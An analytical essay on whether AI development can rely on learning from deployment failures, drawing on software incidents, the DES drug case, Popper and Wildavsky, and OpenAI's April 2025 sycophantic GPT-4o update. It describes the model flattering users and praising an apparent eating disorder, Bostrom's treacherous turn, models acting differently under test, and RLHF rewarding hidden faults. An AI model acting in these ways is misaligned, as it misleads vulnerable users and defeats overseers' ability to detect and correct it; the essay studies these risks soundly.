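# Learning from AI failures in deployment: why errors must be survivable, noticed and traceable

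## How a failure in use becomes a lesson

Field learning means finding and fixing a system's faults by observing what happens when people use it. Testing can reproduce only some of the users, machines and unusual circumstances a product will encounter, so companies release the product, watch how it behaves and repair what goes wrong. AI companies do something similar, called iterative deployment, in which they release successive models to the public partly to learn from their use. Philosophers have defended trial and error on general grounds, but in engineering it is mostly routine.

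People disagree about how far AI development can rely on that routine. Much of the disagreement is about three conditions that many older technologies met without anyone having to arrange them: people must still be able to respond after the failure, someone must notice it, and someone must be able to trace it to a cause they can fix.

### The loop

A company releases a system, and it fails in use in a way that testing did not reveal. Someone sees the event and recognises it as a failure. Investigators find the cause, engineers correct it, and the company releases the new version more widely. The wider release exposes the system to more people and circumstances, so new faults appear and the process repeats.

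Software companies have built systems to do this. In a staged rollout, a company releases a product to a small group first and widens access if no problem appears. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft does this on Azure, its cloud computing service. An update passes through environments called Stage, Canary and Pilot, then lightly loaded regions, then more heavily loaded ones. Throughout, a monitoring service called Gandalf compares fault signals before and after each update. Azure makes more than 300 deployments a day, so Gandalf also has to match each burst of faults to a deployment by time and place. If the damage looks widespread enough, it stops that rollout.

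Gandalf runs a quick analysis that takes about five minutes end to end and a slower one that takes about three hours. The slower one looks for faults across a 30-day window, because some defects appear only when a customer does a particular thing. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts of software on customers' host machines before they reached full production. That figure covers only the rollouts Gandalf flagged and comes from the team that built it, though the team also reported that no bad rollout of this type caused a high-impact outage during the months measured.

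### A change halted within the hour

GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, published the timings of one such halt in its May availability report. On 4 May its engineers were changing the structure of a large, busy database table while the site kept running. The change went on for several hours without trouble until traffic climbed towards its weekly peak. The combined load then used up the database's connections, and requests began to fail across the site. At worst, about 1.3% of requests returned a server error.

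Automated monitoring and on-call staff detected the problem within about three minutes. The staff identified the database change as a contributor and paused it, and the services that depended on the database recovered shortly afterwards. Mitigation took about 33 minutes and full recovery roughly another 30. The failure was small and quickly noticed, and pausing the change also tested the suspected cause, since the symptoms went away once it stopped.

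GitHub then planned to run such changes in quieter hours, slow them automatically when the database is under load, and add a cut-out that pauses them before customers notice anything. These repairs address more than the database change itself, which had been harmless all morning.

A fix can fail like any other release. On 5 May a different GitHub service, which runs automated jobs for customers, lost about 13.5% of its standard jobs in one region. The repair introduced unexpected configuration data, and the next day about 17.1% of standard jobs failed.

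The last step of the loop, wider release, is easy to rush. GitHub was also moving its traffic onto Azure in steps that spring. In its June report, GitHub (2026) said that it had stopped increasing the share for about a month after a stability incident on 21 May. It resumed on 17 June under a new rule that the environment must be verifiably healthy before each increase. It also admitted that the share it had reached was lower than it had hoped, a shortfall that seems to be largely a result of this caution.

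### What the three conditions require

A failure is survivable if people can still correct the system and use the lesson afterward. The same failure can be survivable for some people and not for others. A drug reaction that kills a patient is not survivable for the patient, but it is survivable for the society that can then withdraw the drug. A survivable failure can still cause irreversible harm, which is harm that no later action can undo. The patient's death is irreversible, but medicine can still learn from it.

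People may be unable to reverse a harm that is reversible in principle if it takes away their means of doing so. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a mild example. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites, and on 18 November 2025 its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes. During the outage, the company's own security systems blocked staff from tools they needed for the repair. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach their control panel because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed. Service came back, so the failure was survivable for the company and its customers, but it had damaged part of the capacity to respond.

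Survivability is partly a design choice. Cloudflare released new software in stages, with automatic reversal if something looked wrong, but it sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. Both the November outage and a second one on 5 December spread this way. The second came less than three weeks after the first, when the company had learned of the weakness but not yet fixed it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the repair programme was complete.

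When a failure is not survivable, the loop ends at its second step, and nobody can use the lesson even if it is clear.

The second condition is that someone notices the failure. A silent failure produces no signal that anyone recognises as a failure, and the detection lag is the time from the first failure to its recognition. Even well-monitored software has silent failures. GitHub (2026), reporting on December 2025, described a faulty change on 25 November that stopped activity data from reaching one of its pages. Staff identified the problem on 8 December, thirteen days later. A silent failure is worse than a break in the loop because it looks like success from the outside, which gives the company reason to move on to the wider release.

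Noticing is different from disclosing, which may come later or never. GitHub's staff noticed the database trouble of 4 May within minutes; the company's detailed account appeared on 11 June. In between, GitHub could act on what it had learned about the cause, and other companies making similar changes could not. A company that notices its failures and keeps quiet may have a healthy loop of its own while everyone else repeats the mistake. (Noticing does not guarantee a response either.)

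Tracing a failure involves attribution, establishing which system, action, training cause or human decision produced it. The aim is to find the root cause, the earliest cause whose correction would have prevented the failure and would prevent it from recurring. Timing alone can point to the wrong cause. Li and colleagues reported a faulty update that deleted an important folder without causing any immediate trouble. Later, a customer's update to a different component touched the missing folder and faults appeared, which Gandalf attributed to the second update. Stopping that update would have stopped the faults without fixing the defect in the first one.

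Software engineers have an unusually good way to trace the cause of a failure, because they can undo a change and see what happens. When a routine GitHub deployment set off an incident on 6 August 2026, engineers rolled it back and so confirmed that the new code was not the cause. GitHub (2026) explained in that month's report that the act of deploying had caused the incident by briefly reducing capacity at one site. People who see a failure but cannot trace its cause can withdraw the whole product, or patch the symptom and hope the failure does not recur.

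### DES: the same loop over two decades

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a cheap synthetic oestrogen first made in 1938. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for human use in 1941 and for preventing miscarriage in 1947. Advertisements in medical journals recommended it for every pregnancy.

Diethylstilbestrol did not prevent miscarriages. *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011) cites four clinical trials in the early 1950s that found no evidence of benefit. Use declined, but some doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women, perhaps as late as the 1960s. The trials measured whether the pregnancies went better, and they could not have revealed the most important harm because it had not happened yet.

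Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a very rare cancer, in girls and young women. The hospital had never diagnosed it in that age group before. Then one patient's mother mentioned that she had taken a drug called DES during her pregnancy, and wondered whether it was connected to the tumour.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested the idea in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971) with a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not and looks for differences in their pasts. They matched each of eight patients with four women without the cancer who were born at the same hospital within five days of the patient. They then interviewed all the women's mothers about drugs, bleeding, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages.

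Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, while none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group had. Eight cases were enough because this result was very unlikely to occur by chance. In seven of the matched groups of five mothers, only the patient's mother had taken the drug. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the one mother who took it would be the patient's about one time in five in each group, and about once in 78,000 in all seven.

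Doctors gave DES to women with troubled pregnancies, but those troubles do not seem to explain the cancer in their daughters. Sestili pointed out in 1977, in *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, that some mothers in the comparison group had also had bleeding and earlier miscarriages, and their daughters were healthy. A second study soon confirmed the link between DES and the cancer.

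The researchers in 1971 were still cautious, partly because they could find only one matching cancer among 675 patients treated with DES at another Boston hospital. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a clinical case report, gives a later estimate that fits this finding, roughly one case per 750 exposed daughters. An obstetrician who followed hundreds of these families might have seen nothing wrong. The harm became visible because this cancer was otherwise almost unknown in young people, so a handful of cases in one place stood out. Researchers later found that exposed daughters also have a raised risk of breast cancer after the age of 40. Breast cancer is common, so eight extra cases in a Boston hospital would probably have prompted no questions.

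Most of the delay was biological. The daughters were exposed before birth, and *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports that most of those who developed the cancer were diagnosed between the ages of 14 and 22. Once the tumours began to appear in Boston, doctors needed only about five years to find the cause. Better monitoring could have shortened those five years, but it could have done little about the fifteen or twenty before them.

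Medicine and American society could survive the failure. In 1971 the FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy. But the harm to patients was irreversible, and many of them died. About 700 had joined a research registry by 2014, and their 20-year survival rate was 69%. The correction was also slow to spread, and some countries kept using the drug into the 1980s. Nobody knows how many women took it. Sestili estimated 500,000 to 2 million in the United States, while UChicago Medicine puts the number at 4.8 million.

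### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the conditions interact. The numbers are invented and describe no real technology.

Suppose that each failure is unsurvivable with probability *u*. If it is survivable, it yields a lesson with probability *q*, which is the chance that someone notices it multiplied by the chance that someone then traces it. A failure that is survivable but teaches nothing changes nothing, and everyone waits for the next one. Let *P* be the probability that disaster comes before the first lesson. Disaster can come at once, or the first failure can pass without a lesson and leave everyone back where they started:

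*P* = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*)*P*

Solving for *P* gives:

*P* = *u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*q*)

Now fix *u* at 0.001, so that one failure in a thousand is unsurvivable, and vary only how well people notice and trace.

| Chance of noticing | Chance of tracing | *q* | Disaster before first lesson | Average number of failures until one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12% | 1.2 |
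| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.1% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 4.8% | 48 |

A rare disaster matters more when people learn little from ordinary failures. Each failure carries the same risk of disaster in the bottom row as in the top one. But with poor detection and diagnosis, people go through about 48 failures, on average, before they either learn a lesson or suffer a disaster. The risk that disaster comes first rises almost fortyfold. To bring it back to 0.12% without improving detection or diagnosis, engineers would have to make unsurvivable failures about forty times rarer, at around one in 40,000.

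The formula assumes that failures are independent and that *u* and *q* stay constant, but neither assumption is safe in practice. One shared defect can produce many failures at once, and *u* may rise as a system spreads or gains power. The chance of learning can change too. One young woman with a strange tumour might have seemed like bad luck, but eight in one city led to an investigation. The formula also assumes that each failure is over, and its lesson learned or lost, before the next begins. With DES, doctors had been giving the drug to pregnant women for about two decades before the first cancer appeared.

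## The case for learning by trial and error

The philosopher Karl Popper defended trial and error in the 1940s against people who wanted to rebuild whole societies according to a plan. He called his alternative piecemeal social engineering. A reformer makes a small change to an institution, compares the result with what he expected, watches for unwanted effects and adjusts.

### Popper and the small step

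Popper wanted the steps to be small partly so that people could trace results to their causes and learn from them. An essay on the economics website Econlib quotes his warning against reforms so large and complex that the reformer can no longer "disentangle causes and effects". A government that changes its schools, taxes and courts in the same year may see crime fall, but it will struggle to say why.

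Popper also cared about keeping mistakes survivable. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, describes how Popper replaced the old question of who should rule with the question of how institutions could stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. His answer was democracy, which he described as government that people can remove without bloodshed. Voters who choose a bad government can then correct the mistake at a later election.

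Popper distrusted grand plans partly because of an argument about knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out. What people know affects what they do, and their knowledge grows. Nobody can say today what people will discover later, because knowing a discovery in advance would mean having already made it. So nobody can predict the course of history. This seems right about whole societies, but it doesn't rule out predicting particular dangers. An engineer can work out from existing knowledge that a bridge will fall under a certain load.

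Cornelissen finds the method incomplete because a reformer can learn from experience whether a measure achieved its aim, but not which aim to have. Someone has to settle the aim before anyone can call a result a failure. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had a practical answer in a 1959 essay on "muddling through", where he described officials who compare a few options close to existing policy, pick one and return to the problem later. People who disagree about ultimate aims can often agree on the next small step, and if it turns out badly they can correct it fairly soon.

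Small steps can still add up to a mess. The essay on Econlib uses American health care as an example, citing a book by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav. Each reform addressed a real problem but created new ones, which led to further reforms. After decades of such reforms, Finkelstein and Einav want to replace the whole system. The essay attributes the mess to poor feedback on health policy, which may come late, be misleading or never arrive. It adds that even accurate feedback is useless if the people who receive it have no incentive to act on it.

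### Wildavsky against "trial without error"

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the argument to technology, most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He had already set out much of it in a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) argued that the alternative to learning from mistakes was worse, even though the accident seemed to count against that approach.

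Wildavsky used "trial without error" to mean a rule that nobody may try something new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give such a guarantee for anything really new, so the rule would forbid all of it. Wildavsky thought it would have blocked the steam engine. He also thought the rule rested on a mistake about where safety comes from. First models are rarely reliable, but people find the faults by using them, and the makers of later models learn from those faults. Small trials carry some danger, but they let people find out about larger dangers. With fewer trials, there are fewer mistakes to learn from, and more faults stay in place.

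Forbidding trials also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. If a regulator keeps a useful drug off the market, the people it would have saved die of the disease they already had, and nobody records their deaths as a result of the regulator's decision. Wildavsky similarly argued that the dangers of nuclear power should be compared with those of the other energy sources people could afford, and that the poor would suffer most from paying extra for alternatives.

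Wildavsky believed that wealth itself made people safer. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that safety from accidents and disease had risen along with industry and wealth for the century up to 1970. An article that Aaron and Adam Wildavsky wrote for Econlib cites an estimate by the lawyer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is even roughly true, an expensive safety rule can cause deaths. But the historical trend is weak evidence for letting people try things freely, because clean water, vaccination and a good deal of safety regulation arrived in the same century.

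In his most general argument, Wildavsky contrasts two ways of handling danger. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means keeping the ability to cope with harms after they appear, and learning from them. According to the Econlib article, anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. They often know none of this. Resilience requires less foresight because it draws on general resources, such as money, knowledge and organisation, that help against dangers nobody predicted.

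The two compete for the same resources. The harms that people can imagine are endless, and a society that guards against all of them has less left for the one it failed to imagine. Wildavsky also worried that expensive precautions favour large organisations, which all respond in the same way and may all be wrong together. He wanted a variety of energy sources for this reason, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry. (David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, would soon build a whole theory around keeping decisions easy to reverse.)

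Wildavsky never favoured trying everything. He wrote in his letter that a society which relied only on resilience would overload its ability to respond. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. *Searching for Safety* likewise accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better. The philosopher Robert Goodin thought nuclear power was one of the exceptions. He and Wildavsky disagreed mainly about how many technologies were exceptions, and who had to show that they were.

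DES illustrates a different weakness of trial and error. A danger can be found while a trial is still small only if the harm appears that early, and a huge number of people had already been exposed to DES when the first cancer appeared.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has made the best-known argument of this kind about AI, but it was more cautious at first. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for months because it worried about misuse.

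By March 2022, after customers had been using the larger GPT-3 for well over a year, OpenAI's view had changed. It published a post on what it had learned about misuse. It had worried a great deal about political disinformation, but the misuse it found was more varied and included people promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI had not foreseen some of this misuse at all, and some was much more common than it had expected.

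In February 2023 OpenAI extended the argument to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a post on planning for AGI, it favoured a gradual transition, in which the public and governments see each system and have time to respond before the next. It argued that releasing weaker systems first would also reduce how often developers have only one chance to get something right. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. That April, in a post on its approach to safety, it added that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, since it can't predict every way people will use or abuse its products.

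By March 2025 OpenAI had explained why its approach had changed since GPT-2. It had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, which made it sensible to practice by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

The best supported of the doctrine's three claims is that laboratory tests miss real uses. This is true of ordinary software, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 fits it well.

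The claim that society adapts gradually is about what people outside the company learn, so it depends on disclosure, whereas the company can make its own repairs without it. People also need time to adapt. A school that has just rewritten its homework rules for one model may find that the next model has made them useless.

The case depends mostly on the claim that continuous progress keeps early errors small, which is also the easiest claim to doubt. It holds only if harm grows in small steps, which does not follow from capability growing in small steps. A lock-picking tool might improve gradually for years without opening any new doors, then open all of them after one more small improvement. Small steps also help only if developers can learn from one system before releasing the next. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in roughly its first year, or about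 one every ten weeks. At that pace, a fault that takes six months to appear will still be hidden when the next two updates come out, so developers cannot learn from it before releasing them.

### The flattery update of April 2025

The doctrine's best-documented success involves one of those five updates, a new version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

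OpenAI's staff watched the early use over the next two days. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published two accounts within days. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

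That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains these updates. Late in the process, the model writes answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves.

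The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thought that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose that a flattering answer loses *a* points on the primary signal and gains *b* points on the thumbs signal, and that the two signals have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Training favours the flattering answer whenever

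*w*₂*b* > *w*₁*a*

Before the update, *w*₂ was effectively zero, so flattery never raised the reward. Once the thumbs signal has some weight, flattery raises the reward wherever users like it enough, and reducing *w*₁ makes the problem worse.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of people using the old one, and the small group seemed to like the update. Several expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off, but they were thinking mainly about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.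 OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of response. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether they are pleased. Cornelissen's objection to Popper also applies here, since user approval could count as success or as a symptom of the fault, depending on what ChatGPT was for. OpenAI could call the update a failure because its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

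### How the update met the three conditions

OpenAI could easily survive the failure because it still had the earlier version, and nothing about the fault stopped staff from restoring it. Society could survive it too, but whether every individual user could is less certain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT praised the hunger. Restoring the old version did not undo the effects on a person who really was ill, or who left a job or a marriage that weekend on the model's encouragement. Neither of the company's accounts estimates how many such people there were.

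People noticed the failure quickly, about three days after the release began. One user in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. Journalists were soon asking about it. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it, so users noticed the change without being told to look for it.

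OpenAI could only partly trace the cause. After restoring the old version, it could be fairly confident that the update had caused the trouble, much as GitHub's engineers learned something by undoing a change. But the update contained several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested them separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its "early assessment" was that each may have contributed once they were combined. Popper warned against this situation. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, and the update contained more than three.

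The two accounts also differ a little. The first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, while the second, published days later, described an interaction between several changes. Neither establishes a root cause in the training.

The human decision is much clearer. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, and it overruled experienced testers who were uneasy. It could fix both problems without knowing exactly what each reward signal had done. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. A minor change to a model can still reach hundreds of millions of people in two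 days, so Popper's preference for small steps has to apply to the number of people an update reaches as well as the size of the change.

Learning from deployment worked in this case. Real use exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed, and the company undid it within days and created a test to catch similar faults in future versions. This fits the pattern Wildavsky described, in which experience with an unexpected harm gives people the knowledge they need to anticipate the next one.

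The episode is weaker evidence that the wide release was necessary. The testers had sensed something wrong before launch, and spending a few days asking them what they meant might have been enough to find the fault. The small trial with real users missed it because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing, and the wide release revealed it because people could complain in their own words. OpenAI could have collected such complaints from a few thousand volunteers, which is roughly what it later proposed to do.

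OpenAI also limited this lesson to subtle or emerging problems, such as changes in tone, which it said real-world use helps it find. For severe risks it already knows about, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it said it tests extensively before launch. This resembles Wildavsky's division between resilience and anticipation. But OpenAI's account leaves out severe risks that nobody has thought of, where Wildavsky's argument for trial and error conflicts with his exception for severe harm.

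### If the flattery had been less crude

OpenAI seems to have been lucky that the flattery was so absurd. When a model calls its users divine, people post screenshots. A model that agreed with users slightly too often would probably have received more thumbs-ups and few complaints, and its A/B test would have looked much the same. Slow or subtle influence on users is a large problem in its own right, but even this one case shows a difficulty for the theory of small steps, because a subtler error might have gone unnoticed.

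Small steps make a failure easier to survive and, if each contains only one change, easier to trace, but they also make it harder to notice. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many observations. OpenAI has more than enough users for that, provided it is measuring the right thing. In April 2025 it wasn't measuring sycophancy, and depended on the change being large enough for people to remark on it.

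If the same shift had arrived over five updates instead of one, each version would have seemed normal to people used to the one before, and restoring the previous version would have removed only a fifth of the problem. A sycophancy test would catch this drift if OpenAI compared each new model with a fixed standard, but all five could pass if it compared each model only with its predecessor.

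## The case that some errors must never be tried

Robert Goodin argued against nuclear power in his 1980 article "No Moral Nukes", published a year after Three Mile Island. The industry's defenders expected it to make reactors safe by running them and correcting what went wrong, as other industries had done with their products. Goodin thought trial and error suited only certain cases, and that nuclear power wasn't one of them.

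### Goodin's conditions

Goodin argues that trial and error is appropriate only if people have good reason to expect the errors to be small, and can recognise errors quickly and correct them.

Nuclear power did badly on all of this. Small and catastrophic reactor accidents can have the same physical causes, so a run of small ones doesn't show that the next will be small. Radiation that leaks from a plant or a waste store may cause cancers that appear only years later, while the plant keeps running. Decisions about the waste are also hard to reverse. *Reversible experiments putting geological disposal to the test*, a later paper on burying high-level waste deep underground, counts a technology as reversible only if people can stop developing it and can undo its bad effects. It concludes that deep burial is not reversible by this definition.

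The conditions concern what people know in advance. If nobody had reason to expect a technology's errors to be small, the people who tried it were gambling, even if the errors turned out to be small.

Goodin's conditions cover surviving and noticing errors, but they barely address tracing a failure to its cause. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, gives an example of how hard tracing can be. The pesticide EDB causes cancer in animals at high doses, but people exposed to small amounts have also been exposed to so many other possible causes of cancer that researchers may never be able to tell what EDB did to them. Morone and Woodhouse also found that long delays were common. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Americans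 were using more than 60,000 chemicals commercially, too many for regulators to watch closely.

The political scientist Todd La Porte, who also wrote after Three Mile Island, approached the problem through the organisations that run such technologies. He thought small steps worked best when circumstances change slowly and people can spot errors quickly, then either repair the damage at a reasonable cost or accept it for the sake of larger benefits. Some technologies offer great benefits but do terrible damage if their operators are careless. Society wants the benefits but won't tolerate the damage, so it pushes the operators towards what La Porte called "trials without errors".

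Wildavsky used almost the same phrase for a rule he wanted regulators to reject, but La Porte was describing a predicament. An air traffic controller can't refuse to land any aircraft until someone proves that no collision will happen, and can't learn the job by causing collisions. La Porte and his colleagues later studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where serious mistakes had become remarkably rare. But both had gone through decades of fatal accidents first. Their record is good evidence that people can eventually run a dangerous system with very few errors, but much weaker evidence that anyone can do so from the first day.

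### Wildavsky's reply

Wildavsky had answered much of this before Goodin's article appeared, in the letter he wrote days after Three Mile Island. He argued that if experience is too dangerous to allow, people have only theory to tell them what might go wrong. Goodin seems to have accepted that consequence. His *Political Theory and Public Policy* includes a chapter on overcoming "the errors of incrementalism", in a part of the book about the need for theory. Their real disagreement was over how far to trust predictions about a barely used technology.

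Wildavsky also considered the suggestion that prudent people should simply avoid the worst dangers. He thought this counted severity twice, because anyone who assesses a risk already weighs how likely an event is against how bad it would be. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. On average it kills one person a year, the same as a hazard that reliably kills one person every year. Someone who ranks the accident as worse because it would kill 10,000 people needs a further reason, since the average already includes those deaths.

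A society that loses one person a year to a hazard can study the deaths and do better. An accident that destroys the society's ability to respond also removes the chance to learn from it, and an average of yearly deaths leaves out that loss. Wildavsky's objection is a good one against people who are cautious out of habit, but it doesn't apply to someone who has included the lost chance to recover in the calculation.

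The American record up to the late 1980s looks better for Wildavsky than for his critics. Morone and Woodhouse set out to explain why, despite many warnings, dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. The accident at Three Mile Island exposed people living within fifty miles to, on average, less than 1% of the radiation they received from natural sources in a year. Engineers also learned a good deal from the accident. In the mid-1960s, American nuclear researchers had turned to preventing reactor cores from melting and had stopped studying what a melted core would do. The industry assumed that it would burn through the floor of the containment building. After the accident, an official commission concluded that the core would probably have solidified on the floor. Some studies suggested that earlier predictions of how much radioactive material would escape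 had been ten to a thousand times too high.

So a policy of allowing no errors had left engineers ignorant about the error they feared most, a drawback that Goodin's conditions leave out. But nobody knew in advance that the accident would be so mild, and Morone and Woodhouse credited much of the American record to deliberate precautions.

Other accidents were worse. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. But even the worst nuclear accidents left plenty of people alive to learn from them, and after Chernobyl engineers could study the wreckage and modify other reactors of the same design.

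### The first critical try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what happens when that is no longer true. In a 2002 paper he described existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People cannot manage these by trial and error, he wrote, because an error leaves no opportunity to learn. They have also had no practice. Humanity learned to cope with wars, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through them again and again. (Theorists have since proved related results about computer programs that learn in surroundings where some mistakes are permanent.)

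Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, applied this reasoning to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". A try is critical when the AI is powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He thinks researchers would solve alignment if they had unlimited attempts, after the usual decades of wrong theories and embarrassing mistakes.

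Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide history into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Researchers can test their methods as much as they like beforehand, but the methods have to work afterwards. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach to repair after launch.

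The argument needs four premises:

1. An AI with the wrong goals could become able to kill everyone, or take control for good, whatever people did to stop it.
2. If AI keeps improving, some system will be the first with that ability.
3. Experience with weaker systems will not reliably show how that system behaves.
4. Someone will run such a system before anyone understands AI well enough to do without that experience.

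The claim that some system will be first is close to a truism whether progress is sudden or gradual, so OpenAI's preference for small steps doesn't answer the argument on its own. But gradual progress might make the first dangerous system less dangerous. If many other systems are nearly as capable and under control, people may be able to use them to contain it so that society survives the failure, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect the dangerous system to win anyway.

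The argument depends mostly on the claim about weaker systems. One reason to believe it is that a more capable AI has more options, and nobody can observe what a system does with the chance to seize a country's power grid until it has that chance. The other reason is that an AI might behave well because it is weak. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A system with bad goals that understands its position would cooperate while people could still switch it off, and stop cooperating once they couldn't.

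Bostrom told a story about how this might look from outside. Early driverless vehicles crash, and better ones crash less. The same thing happens in one industry after another, until everyone has learned from long experience that smarter systems are safer. People who warn of danger have a record of being wrong. Then developers build a much smarter system, watch it behave perfectly in a test environment and let it out. Field learning has worked at every stage of this story, and it has taught people something false. (Researchers have since found that some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.)

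The space probe is a less discouraging comparison than Yudkowsky and Soares intend, since many probes have worked. Engineers test the parts, simulate the flight and build in ways to send new software. They can do this because they understand the physics very well and it doesn't change with the size of the rocket. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody understands an AI model that well, since developers train it on data rather than design its inner workings piece by piece. Their argument therefore depends on how little people understand AI, which could change.

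### Wentworth on how the loop breaks

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if trial and correction works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives. So if AI does kill everyone, that process has probably failed somewhere, and researchers who want to prevent this should study how it can fail.

Someone could accept Wentworth's advice about where to focus research and still think that ordinary engineering will probably be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loop works in nine out of ten possible futures and that 1% of those end in disaster, while half of the remaining futures do. The total risk of disaster is then 5.9%, and about 85% of it comes from the futures where the loop fails.

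Wentworth only briefly mentions the two best-known ways for the loop to fail. An AI's capabilities might jump suddenly, so that whichever system makes the jump has to be right the first time. Or the AI might behave well in order to deceive people, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Wentworth finds both dangerous, but he doesn't count either among the most robust ways for the loop to break. He spends the most time on failures that require neither a sudden jump nor a deceptive AI.

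Rewarding the absence of problems can lead people to hide them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting its errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers still run into the faults, and the product slowly gets worse because nobody can see what needs fixing.

Wentworth thinks AI companies do the same when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. This corrects some real faults. But people repeatedly overlook some kinds of mistake, and training doesn't reward a model for avoiding mistakes that its judges never catch. It can even reward turning a visible mistake into one they will miss. Training therefore selects for faults in people's blind spots, and this can happen even in a weak model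 with no awareness that it is hiding anything. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among approaches to alignment because he knows of no other that makes problems harder to see.

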